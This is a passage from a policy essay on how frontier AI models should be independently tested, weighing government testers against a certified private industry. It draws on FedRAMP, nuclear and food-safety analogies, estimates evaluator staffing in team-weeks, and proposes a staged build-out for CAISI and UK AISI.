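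Independence is again the weak point. In a letter to the Senate published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups argues that voluntary commitments reach only as far as companies allow. The coalition asks for mandatory, independent audits and government-set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a moral obligation gives the public no remedy if a company breaks it. The accord's defenders can point out that the text leaves room to turn the commitments into law.

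### Government testers or a private industry

The main disagreement is over whether governments should do the testing themselves. OpenAI's proposed federal rules would rely on a new industry of certified private assessors. Khan questions this because only about five American developers are at the frontier. Government assessors might be faster to set up, would not depend on developers for payment and could work more closely with classified data.

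Much of the argument concerns FedRAMP, the programme that checks whether cloud computing services are secure enough for US agencies. Accredited private assessors examine each service, and officials make the final decision. Khan argues that FedRAMP works this way because there are too many services for the government to assess, which isn't true of frontier developers. The Federation of American Scientists borrows FedRAMP's separation between the assessor and the official who decides. That separation is worth copying even if there are only five companies to assess. However, FedRAMP's assessors work through a long list of known security controls, and no such list exists for frontier AI.

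Nuclear regulation supports Khan's view. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at more than 50 plant sites and recovers most of its costs through fees, so owners pay for inspection without choosing the inspector. If a government can do this at 50 sites, it should be able to do it at five AI companies. But reactors change slowly, and inspectors can compare what they see with a detailed licence. An AI inspector would watch a system that changes every week, and there is far less agreement about what safe operation looks like for AI.

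There is also more work than the number of companies suggests. With the earlier figures of twenty models and five risks for each, evaluators would have to run 100 studies and also monitor the models that companies use only internally. Khan accepts that growing volume could justify a mixed system. But 100 studies would take about six teams, which one well-funded agency could support, so volume alone is a weak reason to create a new industry.

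Supporters of private auditing have a better argument about skill. Brundage and colleagues don't want to rely entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and agility, and Khan agrees that the US government currently lacks the methods and the talent. UK AISI acquired both within about two years, but the US government left CAISI short of money and without a permanent director.

A certified private industry wouldn't be ready sooner than an enlarged CAISI, because someone would have to create the supervisor, write its standards and train more auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest recruiting from universities, whose researchers have many of the necessary skills. They also warn that auditors might avoid the riskiest developers for fear of lawsuits, and propose limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice. Much of this would need legislation.

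Khan's case against starting with a new private industry is stronger than the case for it. But a government monopoly isn't the only alternative, because METR, Apollo, SecureBio and others already exist, and a government could hire them now while it builds its own teams. Keeping some evaluators outside government would also make it harder for an administration to hide a result.

### A possible division of labour

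One workable arrangement would leave most routine testing with developers, give the final decision to a regulator and put independent testers in between. The table shows the estimated independent work in team-weeks, assuming 20 frontier models a year, three weeks for a deep study of one risk and a 50-week working year.

| Job | Who would do it | Work per year |
|---|---|---|
| Light tests of every frontier model | National institutes | 40 team-weeks |
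| Repeats of 20 developer studies | National institutes and private evaluators | 60 team-weeks |
| Deep tests of the five most worrying models, for five risks each | National institutes, with security agencies and FFRDCs on classified parts | 75 team-weeks |
| Continuous work inside five leading developers | Private evaluators whom the developers neither choose nor pay | 250 team-weeks |

The total is 425 team-weeks, or eight and a half teams. If each team had six people, as METR has at Anthropic, that would require about 51 people. Adding the roughly 70 posts that IFP wants for developing evaluations and standards brings the number of people to about 120.

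One country could find about 120 specialists, but three governments that each built the whole system would need about 360, which may be more than exist outside the developers. This is the best practical argument for the International Network to divide the work. Britain might lead on cyber ranges and the United States on tests that need nuclear secrets, and each could repeat a few of the other's tests. If the United States withheld a model again, Britain would at least have the right tests ready when it got access.

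Some overlap between evaluators is worth paying for. In food safety, dairies test raw milk, factories test it again and government inspectors take random samples, so a later check may catch contamination that an earlier one missed. Brundage and colleagues use this example to argue for several layers of AI testing. The layers help only if they differ, since a developer, an institute and a private evaluator that all used the same benchmark would probably miss the same problem.

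Under this arrangement, the regulator would decide what a developer had to do after a bad result. The testers would publish their findings separately, so the public could see if an official approved a model against the evidence.

### What to build first

The first steps don't require new laws. CAISI and UK AISI could publish a list of the models and risks they have tested, agree on a common format for results, and hire private evaluators to fill the gaps, starting with biology. Governments could also require audits before they buy AI for defence or health care, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. This would give developers that sell to governments a reason to take part.

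Next, legislators should create a right of access and a compulsory levy, with a neutral body to assign evaluators. These are worth having even while the testing teams are small. Legislators should wait to set a deadline for finishing every test, because a small team could miss it.

Hiring and test-building should begin immediately and continue throughout. If CAISI received the money in January 2027 and grew as fast as UK AISI did, its testing teams would be complete around September 2028. OpenAI's plan would have CAISI evaluate models, write standards, certify assessors and develop ways to measure AI-driven AI research. CAISI should start with evaluation rather than take on all four together, because the other functions depend on knowing how to evaluate. Khan also warns that new agencies often disappoint when they have to start several unfamiliar functions at the same time.

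Testing before release could become compulsory once CAISI had shown, perhaps over a full year, that it could finish its evaluations on time. By then Commerce would also have the expertise to supervise a National AI Laboratory. If Commerce gave notice in January 2028, the laboratory could open between January and July 2029. An "auditor of auditors" would become more useful as the number of private evaluators grew. While there were only a few, the body that assigned them could also inspect them.

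Any federal override of state laws should come last. The Senate draft would include one from the start, which risks the gap between state and federal rules that Khan fears. Congress could avoid that gap by delaying the override until CAISI has completed a set number of evaluations on time.
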